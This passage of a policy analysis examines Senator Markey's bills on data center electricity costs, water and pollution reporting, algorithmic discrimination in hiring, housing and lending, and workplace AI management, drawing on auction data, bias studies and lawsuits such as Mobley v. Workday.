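| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $6.3 billion | 38% |

Across the four auctions, the extra cost comes to $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of all payments. The yearly amounts have fallen, but PJM now caps the price, which also limits how much any new demand can add. The drop therefore doesn't mean that data centers matter less. Fortune (2026) reported that the latest price would have been $554.72 without the cap, according to a PJM simulation.

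Much of the money pays for data centers that don't exist yet. Of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28, about $6.2 billion was for centers that were still unbuilt but might open in time, according to Utility Dive. Forecasts of data center demand are unreliable. Utilities in PJM have since cut theirs, and a planned emergency purchase of extra capacity could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630 (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). In November, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it takes data centers out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

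Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction. Large technology companies promised at the White House in March to protect other customers from higher prices. Bowring says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys in the same auction.

Capacity is only part of the cost of power. PJM's total wholesale cost rose from $55.52 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to $82.67 in 2025. Capacity made up 35 percent of that increase and transmission 3 percent. Most of the rest was the cost of the electricity itself, which depends heavily on natural gas prices but also rises with demand from data centers. Data center load accounted for 9 percent of wholesale costs in the first part of 2026, according to *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026).

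According to E&E News' *Data center boom sparks sticker shock for PJM ratepayers*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, projected that forecast data center growth would cost an average family in the region about $70 more a month by 2028. That projection seems high now that utilities have lowered their forecasts and PJM has kept a price cap.

### The Maryland man's bill

The agenda's other example is a 57-year-old Maryland man living on disability payments, whose energy bills rose 80 percent over three years. Markey describes the increase as "tied to" data centers in the man's region. He cites a September 2025 Bloomberg investigation, which found that most of the places where wholesale prices had risen were within 50 miles of major data center activity. This correlation doesn't establish that data centers caused the increases, because they also cluster around large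 cities, where power lines were already crowded.

Markey's version doesn't fit the timing, because higher capacity prices did not reach bills until June 2025, about four months before Bloomberg published its story. They can't explain most of a three-year increase. Kunkel put their effect at $18 a month for an average household in western Maryland. If the man's bill went from $120 to $216, for example, $18 would be less than a fifth of the increase. In Washington, D.C., bills rose by an average of $21 a month that June, and the city's ratepayer advocate attributed only $10 of that increase to capacity prices.

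A household's bill also depends on the weather, how much power it uses and whether it heats with gas, so this man's bills are weak evidence of what data centers cost a typical customer.

### Water and the Georgia well

Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water, which then can't go back to the local supply. Others circulate the same water in a closed loop, which saves water but usually takes more electricity.

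The Department of Energy projects that the largest data centers will together use between 16 billion and 33 billion gallons of water a year by 2028. Markey includes this projection in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026). The upper figure is about 90 million gallons a day, less than 0.3 percent of what American public water systems withdraw. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimates for 2023 imply that the power plants supplying data centers use roughly twelve times as much water as the centers themselves.

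National totals don't show how a large data center affects a single town. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The city had gone to court to protect the figure as a trade secret, and released it only after a legal fight with a newspaper. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on the industry, warns that companies increasingly plan to build where water is scarce.

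Markey's agenda gives an example of a different kind of water problem. A woman in rural Georgia says her well filled with sediment and lost pressure after construction began on a nearby data center. She can't drink the water and fills her toilet tank with a bucket. The developer denies responsibility. The BBC, Markey's source, identified the developer as Meta and reported that a groundwater study the company commissioned found no harmful effect from the data center.

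Construction could plausibly have damaged the well, because blasting and digging can loosen sediment or change how groundwater flows. But wells also fail because of drought, age or a faulty pump, and a study the developer paid for is not a neutral test. Better evidence would be water samples and well levels from before construction, and records from other wells nearby. Without those, the timing supports her account but doesn't prove it. Limits on cooling water would not have helped her, because the trouble started during construction.

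### Air pollution and noise

Data centers cause air pollution through the power plants that supply the grid, gas turbines on site, and diesel backup generators. Researchers at Caltech and the University of California, Riverside, estimated in 2024 that the resulting illness and early deaths could cost the country around $20 billion a year by about 2030. They estimated emissions and used an EPA model to convert the pollution into health costs. The result depends on how fast the industry grows and how clean its power is. Much of the harm would fall on people far from any data center, because pollution from power plants travels.

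On-site turbines threaten neighbors more directly. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its data center before it had an air permit, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need one. Tests for the city found no dangerous pollution levels, but critics pointed out that the tests had not measured ozone. Steve Cohen, who represents Memphis in the House, joined Markey at a 2025 event on local harm from data centers, according to *The Data Center Next Door* (Office of Senator Markey, 2025).

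Diesel generators are dirtier per hour, but most run only for tests and power cuts. Virginia's audit commission found that the generators contributed only a small part of northern Virginia's air pollution. Their share could grow if data centers used them more often to relieve the grid.

Data center noise comes mostly from cooling fans, which can run day and night. Many local noise limits use a decibel scale that gives little weight to low-pitched sound, so a data center can comply and still keep people awake with its hum. Long exposure to traffic noise is bad for sleep and the heart, but there is very little research on the health of people who live near data centers. The evidence so far is mainly complaints and scattered measurements.

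### What companies would have to report

The AI Environmental Impacts Act is Markey's attempt to fill these gaps. It would apply to anyone who operates an AI data center with a peak load or maximum capacity above 50 megawatts, counting connected sites together. Each operator would report to the EPA every year on:

- electricity use, including how much comes from the grid, on-site generation and backup systems
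- water use
- local air and water pollution
- noise and light
- electronic waste

The EPA would write the detailed rules, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would convene a group of experts and community representatives to advise it. The EPA would also have one year to study how AI affects the environment and energy costs, and would have to hold hearings in each of its regions.

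Under the 2024 version, reporting would have been voluntary and NIST would have run the system. The new version would make reporting mandatory and put the EPA in charge, with the power to fine companies. This is a big improvement, because the companies with the worst figures would have had the least reason to report them voluntarily.

The fines are weak, however. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) announced "fines levied for those that fail to comply", but under the bill the EPA "may" fine an operator, and only if the operator still hasn't submitted a report six months after the deadline. The EPA would base the amount on the size of the facilities and the length of the delay. For an incomplete report, the bill provides only for "corrective action". The bill also sets no deadline for the EPA to write its reporting rules, so an administration that disliked the law could delay the first reports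 for years.

Another weak point is the exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, which the EPA would leave out of the reports it publishes online. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, that exemption can cover information that a company customarily keeps private, as many do with their water and power use. The bill does direct the EPA to have companies write reports in a form it can publish, but it would be safer to state in the bill that total water and electricity use are never confidential.

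The annual reports would most improve the evidence on water, noise and local pollution. Researchers could compare hundreds of sites, and a town considering a new data center could look up the same company's older ones. In Markey's announcement, Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen complained that communities can't evaluate proposals when developers keep the details behind nondisclosure agreements. The bill would only partly solve that problem, because it would not require reports on centers that aren't running yet. It would address damage during construction, like the alleged damage to the Georgia well, only as a topic for the EPA's study.

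Markey's bill would do less about electricity costs. Operators would not have to disclose what they pay for power or who paid for their grid connection, and only the one-time study would cover effects on other customers. Those numbers are politically important. In October, a Senate report co-written by Elizabeth Warren, Markey's fellow Massachusetts Democrat, accused major technology companies of misleading the public about the costs and benefits of their data centers, according to *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech's Case for AI Data Centers* (Popli, 2026). The annual reports required by Markey's bill would help the public check the companies' environmental claims but not their promises about electricity bills.

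### Other bills in Congress

Several other bills address the same costs, and they differ most in whether they would require anything.

| Bill | Who it covers | Main rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Large data centers | States must consider making them pay for grid upgrades | None for data centers |
| GRID Act | 20 megawatts or more | Centers must leave the grid | At least $1 million a day |
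| No Harm Data Centers Act | More than 50 megawatts | FERC sets their rates and includes all construction costs | Up to $10 million a day |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium | New AI data centers | No construction until national safeguards exist | Not stated in the summary |

The Ratepayer Protection Act has come closest to passing. The House approved it 417 to 3 (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). It passed easily partly because it requires little. State regulators would have to start considering new rules within a year and finish within two, but could then decide to change nothing. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked it in the Senate on September 17, saying that Congress should pass "real legislation, with real teeth" (Roll Call, 2026, *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate*). His alternative, the GRID Savings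 Act, would require large users to finance the grid infrastructure they need. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, then blocked that bill.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act*, which is unrelated to Heinrich's similarly named bill, is much stricter. It would require new data centers to get all their power, including backup, from sources off the grid. Existing ones could stay connected for up to ten years if the Energy Department certified every year that they did not raise other customers' rates, and they could pay credits to offset any increase. Taking data centers out of the auctions would directly address the capacity problem. But other customers would lose the chance to share fixed costs with them, and many companies would probably build gas plants on site, which would be worse for the neighbors' air. The bill would also make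 companies disclose their agreements with utilities, which Markey's reporting bill would not.

Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, would keep data centers on the grid but give FERC control of their retail rates. His *No Harm Data Centers Act* (2026) would make those rates include the full cost of building the lines and power plants data centers need, and would ban utilities from shifting that cost to others. It would also stop courts from enforcing nondisclosure agreements about data center construction against elected officials, which would help with Slocum's complaint.

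Landsman's ban on shifting construction costs would leave most of the extra $29.4 billion in PJM in place, because most of it comes from a higher price for all capacity, including plants that already existed. The Ratepayer Protection Act has the same limitation. Markey's clean power requirement comes closer to Bowring's solution because it would make data centers bring new supply. How much it lowered capacity prices would depend on the type of supply, since PJM counts only a small part of a solar farm's maximum output toward its capacity needs.

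Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop AI data center construction until Congress adopted safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. One condition is that new or upgraded AI data centers must not increase consumers' bills, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reports that most lawmakers in both parties reject the idea, and that John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said it would help hand the lead in AI to China. A pause could lower prices in future auctions by taking unbuilt centers out of the forecast, but it would do little about the capacity that PJM has already bought, which customers will pay for until May 2029.

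## How would the civil rights bills find and stop biased algorithms?

Markey's AI Civil Rights Act (S. 3308) would ban companies from selling or using algorithms that discriminate in important decisions, and would require them to check for bias before and after an algorithm goes into use. His Eliminating BIAS Act (S. 3680) would require federal agencies to employ people who study bias in the algorithms those agencies use, fund or regulate. He introduced the first bill on December 2, 2025, and the second on January 15, 2026.

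The AI Civil Rights Act is mostly about disparate impact, which occurs when a rule or tool that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intent. Hiring software can have a disparate impact on Black applicants even if it has no data on race, because a zip code or a gap in employment can stand in for race.

### A hiring example

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that scores job applicants and recommends some for interviews. It recommends 360 of 600 white applicants, or 60 percent, and 180 of 400 Black applicants, or 45 percent. Dividing 45 by 60 gives an impact ratio of 0.75.

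The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has used a rule of thumb since 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate, the difference deserves a closer look. The supermarket's software falls below that threshold. It recommended 180 Black applicants and would have had to recommend 192 to reach four fifths.

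Investigators also check whether the gap could be luck. The usual test divides the gap by the variation that chance alone would produce, using the overall selection rate of 54 percent:

(0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.54 × 0.46 × (1/600 + 1/400)) ≈ 4.7

A result of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant, so 4.7 is very unlikely to be due to chance. If only 60 white and 40 Black people had applied and the selection rates were the same, the result would be about 1.5, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

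A company that fails both tests hasn't necessarily broken the law. The tests only show that it has something to explain.

### When would the bill excuse the gap?

Disparate impact has been part of American employment law since the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

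The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* has a similar test. A gap is "unjustified" if the company can't show that the practice behind it is "necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, and nondiscriminatory interest", or if another practice could serve the same interest with a smaller gap.

Say the supermarket's software gives lower scores to people with long commutes, because they tend to quit sooner, and Black applicants live farther from the stores on average. The chain would have to show that it needs to consider commuting distance to keep turnover down. Even then it would lose if, for example, asking people which shifts they could work predicted turnover just as well and left a smaller racial gap in scores.

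The bill is stricter than current employment law in several ways. A company could lose because of an alternative it had never heard of, since the bill doesn't require the company to have refused one. The bill leaves unclear who has to prove that the alternative exists. Courts would presume that the algorithm is a single practice, so an applicant wouldn't have to identify which of several hundred inputs caused the gap. That presumption seems fair to me as policy, because the vendor can inspect the software and the applicant can't.

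The bill sets no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule. Its list of protected characteristics is longer than the one in employment law. Besides race, sex, religion, age and disability, it includes immigration status, limited English proficiency, source of income, income level and medical conditions.

### Following the software through the bill

The supermarket's software would be a "covered algorithm" because it uses machine learning, or a similarly complex technique, and affects who gets a job. The same goes for algorithms that affect housing, credit, insurance, health care, education, utilities, criminal justice, elections or government benefits. An algorithm that only helps a human decide would also be covered. A fixed rule, such as rejecting everyone without a high school diploma, is probably too simple to count, though the FTC could extend the definition.

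The vendor is the developer and the supermarket chain is the deployer. The bill gives both duties and doesn't exempt small companies. But it defines a deployer as someone who uses an algorithm "for a commercial act". That probably leaves out a police department that uses a risk score, so only the company that sold the score would have to evaluate it.

Before the chain used the software, the vendor and the chain would each make a preliminary evaluation of whether it could plausibly cause harm. Harm includes any non-trivial adverse effect on people because of a protected characteristic. A company that finds no plausible harm could go ahead after sending the FTC its reasons.

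If harm is plausible, the company must hire an independent auditor. The auditor can't have helped build or use the software and can't have a financial interest in either company beyond the fee. The vendor's auditor would examine the design, the training data and any tests across demographic groups. The chain's auditor would examine how the chain plans to use the software and what it replaces. Both would look for disparate impact and recommend ways to reduce it. Within 30 days, the company would send the full evaluation to the FTC and publish a summary.

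The company would then have to take reasonable measures against any harm the auditor found. It would also have to certify that the software is unlikely to cause harm or disparate impact, and that its benefits to the people affected probably outweigh its harms. This certification requirement could block software that the bill's ban on discrimination allows. A gap that the company can justify isn't a disparate impact under the bill, but it might still be a "harm", and then the company could not honestly certify the software.

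Every year after that, the chain would check whether the software had caused harm. If it found none, it would report that to the FTC. If it found some, it would hire an auditor again and send the vendor a summary of the results. The vendor would have to review the summaries from all its customers once a year. This could help because a single employer may have too few applicants to notice a pattern.

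**Disclosure.** Both companies would publish a description of their practices, and the chain would also need a notice of at most 500 words. It would send the notice directly to people it already has a relationship with, but for everyone else it would only need to post the notice on its website. Many job applicants would therefore have to look for it. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites experts who say one reason there are few lawsuits is that applicants don't know about the software.

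The disclosure section also appears to contain a drafting mistake. Every company would have to publish a sentence that begins "The audit of this algorithm was conducted", even if it found no plausible harm and never hired an auditor.

### Where the agenda promises more than the text

| Topic | Agenda's summary | Bill text |
|---|---|---|
| Audits before use | Companies conduct "independently audited assessments" | An auditor is necessary only if the company finds harm plausible |
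| Appeals | People get a right to appeal to a human | The FTC decides when and how people can appeal |
| Opting out | Not mentioned | The FTC decides when people can ask for a human decision instead |

Supporters of the bill have described the audits just as broadly. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a legal advocacy group, wrote in a one-page summary that independent third parties would examine AI before its release and then yearly. The group did not mention there that the company would first do its own evaluation (Lawyers' Committee, 2025).

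A more detailed summary from Senator Markey's office correctly states that a company needs an auditor only if its preliminary evaluation finds that harm is possible. Lawyers' Committee (2023) proposed this two-step design before the bill, in a model law that called for a "short form" evaluation first and an auditor only where harm is plausible.

The two steps make sense because auditing every scheduling tool and chatbot would waste money. "Plausible" is also a low threshold. Given the research on hiring software, a vendor would struggle to explain to the FTC why bias in its product wasn't plausible. An audit is easier to avoid at the yearly check, because the company needs an auditor only if it finds actual harm. A company that doesn't collect data on race or age is unlikely to find any, and the bill doesn't require it to collect that data.

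The FTC would have two years to write rules on appeals and opt-outs. It would have to weigh people's control over decisions against what is practical for companies, so it could offer an appeal to everyone an algorithm turns down for an apartment, or limit appeals to a few kinds of decisions. The bill tells the FTC to study whether a right to an explanation is feasible, but doesn't create one.

### What federal agencies would have to do

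The *Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2026* would apply to any federal agency that uses, buys, funds, regulates or advises on an algorithm that could materially affect people's access to programs, economic opportunities or rights. That probably includes most of the government. The Social Security Administration would be covered if it used such an algorithm to flag benefit claims, and a bank regulator would be covered because it oversees lenders that use them.

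Each of these agencies would need a civil rights office that employs experts and technologists who work on bias. Within a year, and then every two years, the office would report to Congress on:

- the state of the technology in the agency's field and the risks of bias
- what the agency has done to reduce harm
- whom it has consulted, including companies, civil rights groups, workers and the people affected
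- what new laws or administrative action it recommends

The head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division would also have a year to set up a working group with a member from each of these offices. The bill gives the group no tasks or deadlines of its own.

This bill is much weaker than the AI Civil Rights Act. The offices could not stop an agency from using a biased algorithm, and they would not have to test any algorithm, list the ones in use or publish their reports. Their independence is also doubtful. In 2025 the Trump administration cut almost the whole staff of the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, and an office head who fears the same may write a very cautious report. Congress would still learn which agencies had done nothing.

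GovInfo's *Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2026* (2026) lists the House version as H.R. 7110, sponsored by Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat. Neither version appears to have moved since both went to committee in January. LegiScan's *Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2026* (2026) shows the Senate bill still in the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

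### How often is hiring software biased?

The best evidence comes from a study of real job applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All had gone through pymetrics, a company that scores applicants by how they play online games. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. It then recommended applicants whose play looked more like the staff's.

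Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, above four fifths. But when the researchers looked at each position separately, as employment law normally does, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in about 10.6 percent of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3 percent. Those positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants. If the software had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful one, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

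Pooling results across jobs can hide a problem. Suppose the software recommends 80 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants for one job, and does the reverse for another. If equal numbers of each group apply for each job, both groups average 65 percent and the pooled ratio is 1.0, although the ratio for each job is only 0.63.

The study is limited because about 60 percent of applicants didn't report their race. The researchers also had no independent measure of who would have been good at the job, and they couldn't tell whether a fairer model was available. Their results therefore show gaps that a company would have to justify under Markey's bill, but not how many it could justify. The results come from a single vendor, and software that reads resumes may behave differently. The researchers didn't know whom employers finally hired. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness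 audit of a public employment agency, similarly distinguishes how a hiring tool behaves from what the whole hiring process produces.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that, among people who applied for ten positions, the software rejected 4 percent from all ten, more than chance would predict. In a simulation, people had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The bill would usually give these people no claim unless the rejections were connected to a protected characteristic.

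### Language models that read resumes and loan applications

Newer hiring software often uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Researchers usually test these models for bias by changing only the name on a resume. A 2024 University of Washington study used three models to compare resumes with job descriptions and found that the models favored names associated with white people in 85 percent of tests. In 2025, Jiafu An and colleagues gave five well-known models about 361,000 made-up resumes. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications and scored Black men lower, though the differences in the chance of getting hired were only about one to three percentage points.

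Some tests have found bias in favor of Black and female candidates. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found in 2025 that models that seemed fair in a simple test began to favor these candidates once the instructions included realistic details about the company, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percent. Markey's bill would cover this bias too, since it protects people of every race and sex.

In 2024, researchers at Lehigh University asked language models to judge mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's race and credit score. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants did for the same chance of approval. Telling the models to avoid bias removed most of that gap.

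Algorithms can still be biased when names and race are left out. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English, none of which mentioned race, and asked for predictions about the writers. The models matched the writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In made-up criminal trials, they convicted those writers 69 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for writers of standard American English.

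All these models are now out of date, and none of the experiments measured a real employer's or bank's decisions. The experiments are better evidence that bias is possible, and that its size and direction vary between models, than of how much bias applicants face today. That variation is a reason to test regularly. Complying with the bill could be expensive, though, because it requires a new evaluation after every "material change", and replacing the language model inside a product would probably count as one.

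### The Massachusetts tenant and the Workday lawsuit

The agenda's example of a biased algorithm is a Massachusetts woman who was denied an apartment in 2021 because of a low tenant screening score. Senator Markey's office writes that she appealed with references showing 16 years of on-time rent, but was told nobody could override the score. She sued, alleging discrimination by race and income.

The woman, Mary Louis, had a housing voucher that would have covered much of her rent. Her lawsuit alleged that the score, from SafeRent, counted credit history but ignored vouchers, and that this hurt Black and Hispanic applicants in particular. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. It also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an independent organization validated the score. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the score was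 discriminatory.

The AI Civil Rights Act would have required SafeRent to consider the score's effect on voucher holders before selling it, because source of income is a protected characteristic. Louis would have had a right to a human appeal only if the FTC's rules covered rental applications.

The most important hiring case is still going on. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large maker of personnel software, in 2023 after employers using its software repeatedly rejected him. He and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Workday replies that its tools assess only qualifications and that its customers make the decisions. The first point is a good answer to a charge of deliberate discrimination, but disparate impact doesn't depend on intent.

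Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court has decided Workday is not an employment agency but could be liable as an "agent" of the employers. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with a claim that the software screens people out based on signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* interprets her ruling to mean that a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in hiring.

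More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. On November 10, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse class actions on the other claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argued that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also said that the plaintiffs' expert had not analyzed age, because the data contained no ages, and that applicants described the same silence and rejections from employers that had never turned on its AI features. The court has not ruled on these arguments, and the hearing is on March 9, 2027.

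Markey's bill would settle some of the dispute between the two sides. A vendor would have duties as a developer, so nobody would need to prove that it was an employer's agent. Workday has also argued that federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate impact claim, and two federal appeals courts agree, HR Dive reported. The bill covers age discrimination and makes no such exception for applicants. But it would not supply the missing ages, so a future plaintiff could have the same trouble proving a gap.

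### Do mandatory audits work?

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias in the past year. Employers must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and race, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit.

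Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. For a 2024 study, students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Some of the other employers were surely breaking the law, but others may not have used such tools, or may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. It covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

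The city hasn't checked very hard. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $1,500 per violation per day, which would add up quickly if the city imposed it. But in December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

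The audits that do exist may miss a lot of bias. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from different jobs and even different employers, the same method that made the pymetrics software look fair. Early tests can also be misleading. Researchers paid by pymetrics inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company built them to avoid adverse impact, but many of the company's models had an adverse impact when real people applied.

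Markey's bill would avoid some of these problems. It covers tools that merely help a human decide, applies to vendors as well as employers, and would require companies to act on what an audit finds. A company that decided its tool wasn't a covered algorithm would still file nothing, as in New York. The bill also doesn't require auditors to check each job separately, although the FTC could add that requirement in its rules.

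There is no good evidence yet that New York's audits have changed whom employers hire. With so few audits and so little enforcement, we can learn more from the city's experience about how to write such a law than about whether audits reduce bias.

### Cost and vague standards

The cost objection is strongest for small deployers. If 2,000 landlords used the same tenant score and harm was plausible, each would need an auditor, even if the vendor had already paid for its own audit. At an illustrative $20,000 each, that comes to $40 million for a single product. Letting small deployers rely on the vendor's audit if they follow its instructions would be cheaper and probably almost as good, although landlords use scores differently, and one with a very high cutoff may exclude far more people than another.

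The bill also sets no effective date, so its duties would apply as soon as it became law, even though the FTC would have up to two years to specify what a preliminary evaluation should consider.

Another complaint is that the standards are vague, as with the protection for income level. A lender's algorithm will almost always favor people with higher incomes. The bill makes an exception for "the ability to pay for a specific good or service", which would probably cover a borrower's ability to repay a loan but might not cover an insurer's use of credit history. Supporters could point out that courts have applied words like "necessary" to employment tests for more than fifty years, though those courts had a shorter list of protected groups and far fewer kinds of decisions to consider.

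### Which kind of fairness?

Fairness has several reasonable definitions, and an algorithm often can't satisfy all of them. In this example, the groups differ in how many people would do the job well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would do the job well | 60 | 40 |
| Recommended | 60 | 40 |
| Recommended and would do well | 45 | 30 |

In both groups, 75 percent of the people recommended would do well, and the software recommends 75 percent of the people who would do well. The software is fair by those measures, but its impact ratio is 40 divided by 60, or 0.67, which fails the four-fifths test. To pass, it would have to recommend eight more people from group B with lower scores. If two of those eight would do well, the share of recommended people in group B who would do well falls from 75 to 67 percent.

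Computer scientists proved in 2016 that this kind of conflict is generally unavoidable. If groups succeed at different rates, an imperfect score can't both mean the same thing for each group and have the same error rates for each.

The bill starts from the gap in outcomes and then lets the company justify it. The vendor in this example would have a decent defense. The bill doesn't settle how much accuracy a company must give up for a smaller gap, because a slightly less accurate alternative might or might not "serve" the same interest. Civil rights groups would also question the second row of the table, because employers usually measure job performance by supervisors' ratings or by who already works there, and both can reflect past discrimination.

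### The administration's objection

President Trump rejects disparate impact altogether. In April 2025 he signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to make enforcing it a lower priority. He argues that employers who fear a lawsuit over statistics will hire by race, even if they have never discriminated against anyone.

The worry has some basis. Federal law forbids employers to adjust test scores by race. In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, Connecticut, for throwing out a promotion exam because too few Black firefighters had done well on it. An employer whose software shows a racial gap can be held liable for ignoring it or for correcting it the wrong way.

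But a company can reduce a gap without treating anyone differently by race. The supermarket, for example, could stop using commuting distance for everybody. A law that banned only deliberate discrimination would also miss most biased software, because the people who build it usually don't intend to discriminate. The ACLU of Oregon similarly argues that the bill's focus on disparate impact gives people concrete protection from discriminatory models.

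An executive order can't repeal the disparate impact protection that Congress wrote into employment law in 1991, and private lawsuits like Mobley's can continue without the government's help. The AI Civil Rights Act would extend that protection to areas such as credit and insurance, where the law is less settled. But it would leave the rules on preliminary evaluations, appeals and opt-outs to the FTC, whose members the president appoints. The bill would depend less on those appointees if the law itself required an audit of every hiring, tenant screening and lending algorithm, whatever the company's own evaluation concluded.

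## What could employers no longer do with AI and monitoring?

Under Markey's three workplace bills, employers could no longer leave most of a hiring or firing decision to software or collect whatever data they liked. Large warehouses could not set a pace that interferes with workers' health and safety. Employers could still use software to schedule, score and watch workers, and they could still replace workers with AI.

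The case of the driver in the agenda shows how the rules would work. Bloomberg, Markey's source, identified him as Stephen Normandin. He had delivered packages around Phoenix for almost four years through Amazon Flex, whose drivers are independent contractors using their own cars. Software tracked his deliveries and rated him. He said it penalized him for problems he couldn't control, such as locked gates at apartment complexes. Amazon replied that such complaints did not represent most drivers' experience.

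### What does "primarily relying" mean?

The central rule of the No Robot Bosses Act varies in strength from one version to another.

| Version | What employers may not do |
|---|---|
| Markey's June announcement | Rely on automated systems for work-related decisions |
| The agenda | Rely on them "primarily" |
| Senate bill | Rely on them "predominantly" |
| House bill | Rely on them "exclusively" |

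The broad wording in the first row, from *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act* (Senator Markey's office, 2026), overstates the bill. The agenda's "primarily" paraphrases the Senate wording fairly, but according to Biometric Update's *US senators target AI, biometric surveillance in the workplace*, the Senate bill does not define how much human involvement is enough.

Suppose software recommends firing 200 drivers and a supervisor approves the whole list in an hour, or 18 seconds per driver. Under the House wording, the company could argue that it didn't rely exclusively on the software. Such a quick review would be harder to defend under the Senate wording, but a court would still have to decide whether, say, five minutes per driver was enough.

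The House bill uses a weaker verb but adds a separate condition. Under the text from Representative Bonamici's office, an employer could not use the software's output at all unless a person with relevant experience "independently corroborates" it. An eighteen-second review would almost certainly fail that test, so the House version may be stricter.

Under the House bill, an employer could use a system only after testing whether it works, whether it complies with employment discrimination law and whether it could have a discriminatory impact. An independent party would then have to test it for bias every year, and the results would be public. The system would also have to comply with NIST's risk management framework for AI, which is odd because the framework is voluntary guidance and doesn't define what counts as complying.

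The Senate bill would require both the developer and the employer to evaluate a system before use, including its effects on privacy, safety, wages and schedules. Employers would have to repeat the assessment every year, publish a redacted summary and keep the records for at least ten years. Hiring software would also fall under the AI Civil Rights Act, so a vendor could have to evaluate the same product twice.

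Applicants would get a notice before the software processed their application, and workers would generally get one before a decision. Under the Senate bill, the notice would name the system and its operator, list its inputs and performance standards, and explain how to dispute a decision. Employers would have to give this notice at least seven days before dismissing or disciplining a worker, cutting benefits or imposing a more burdensome schedule, except in cases of egregious misconduct. The House bill requires a general notice beforehand but gives the employer up to seven days after a decision to explain the data and reasoning behind it, so a driver could lose his income before getting an explanation.

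The agenda promises workers an appeal to a human. The House bill clearly provides one, and the person who hears the appeal can't be the one who corroborated the software's output. According to Biometric Update, the Senate bill would let workers opt out of automated management and get a human supervisor with the authority to make decisions, and would let applicants demand a human review. Under either bill, the human could still agree with the software.

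### What could an employer record?

The Stop Spying Bosses Act would reverse the usual rule for workplace data. American employers can mostly collect what they want unless a specific law forbids it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2026), which agrees with Biometric Update's account of the Senate bill on the main points, they could collect data only for these purposes:

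- letting a worker do an essential part of the job
- ensuring the quality of goods and services
- assessing performance periodically
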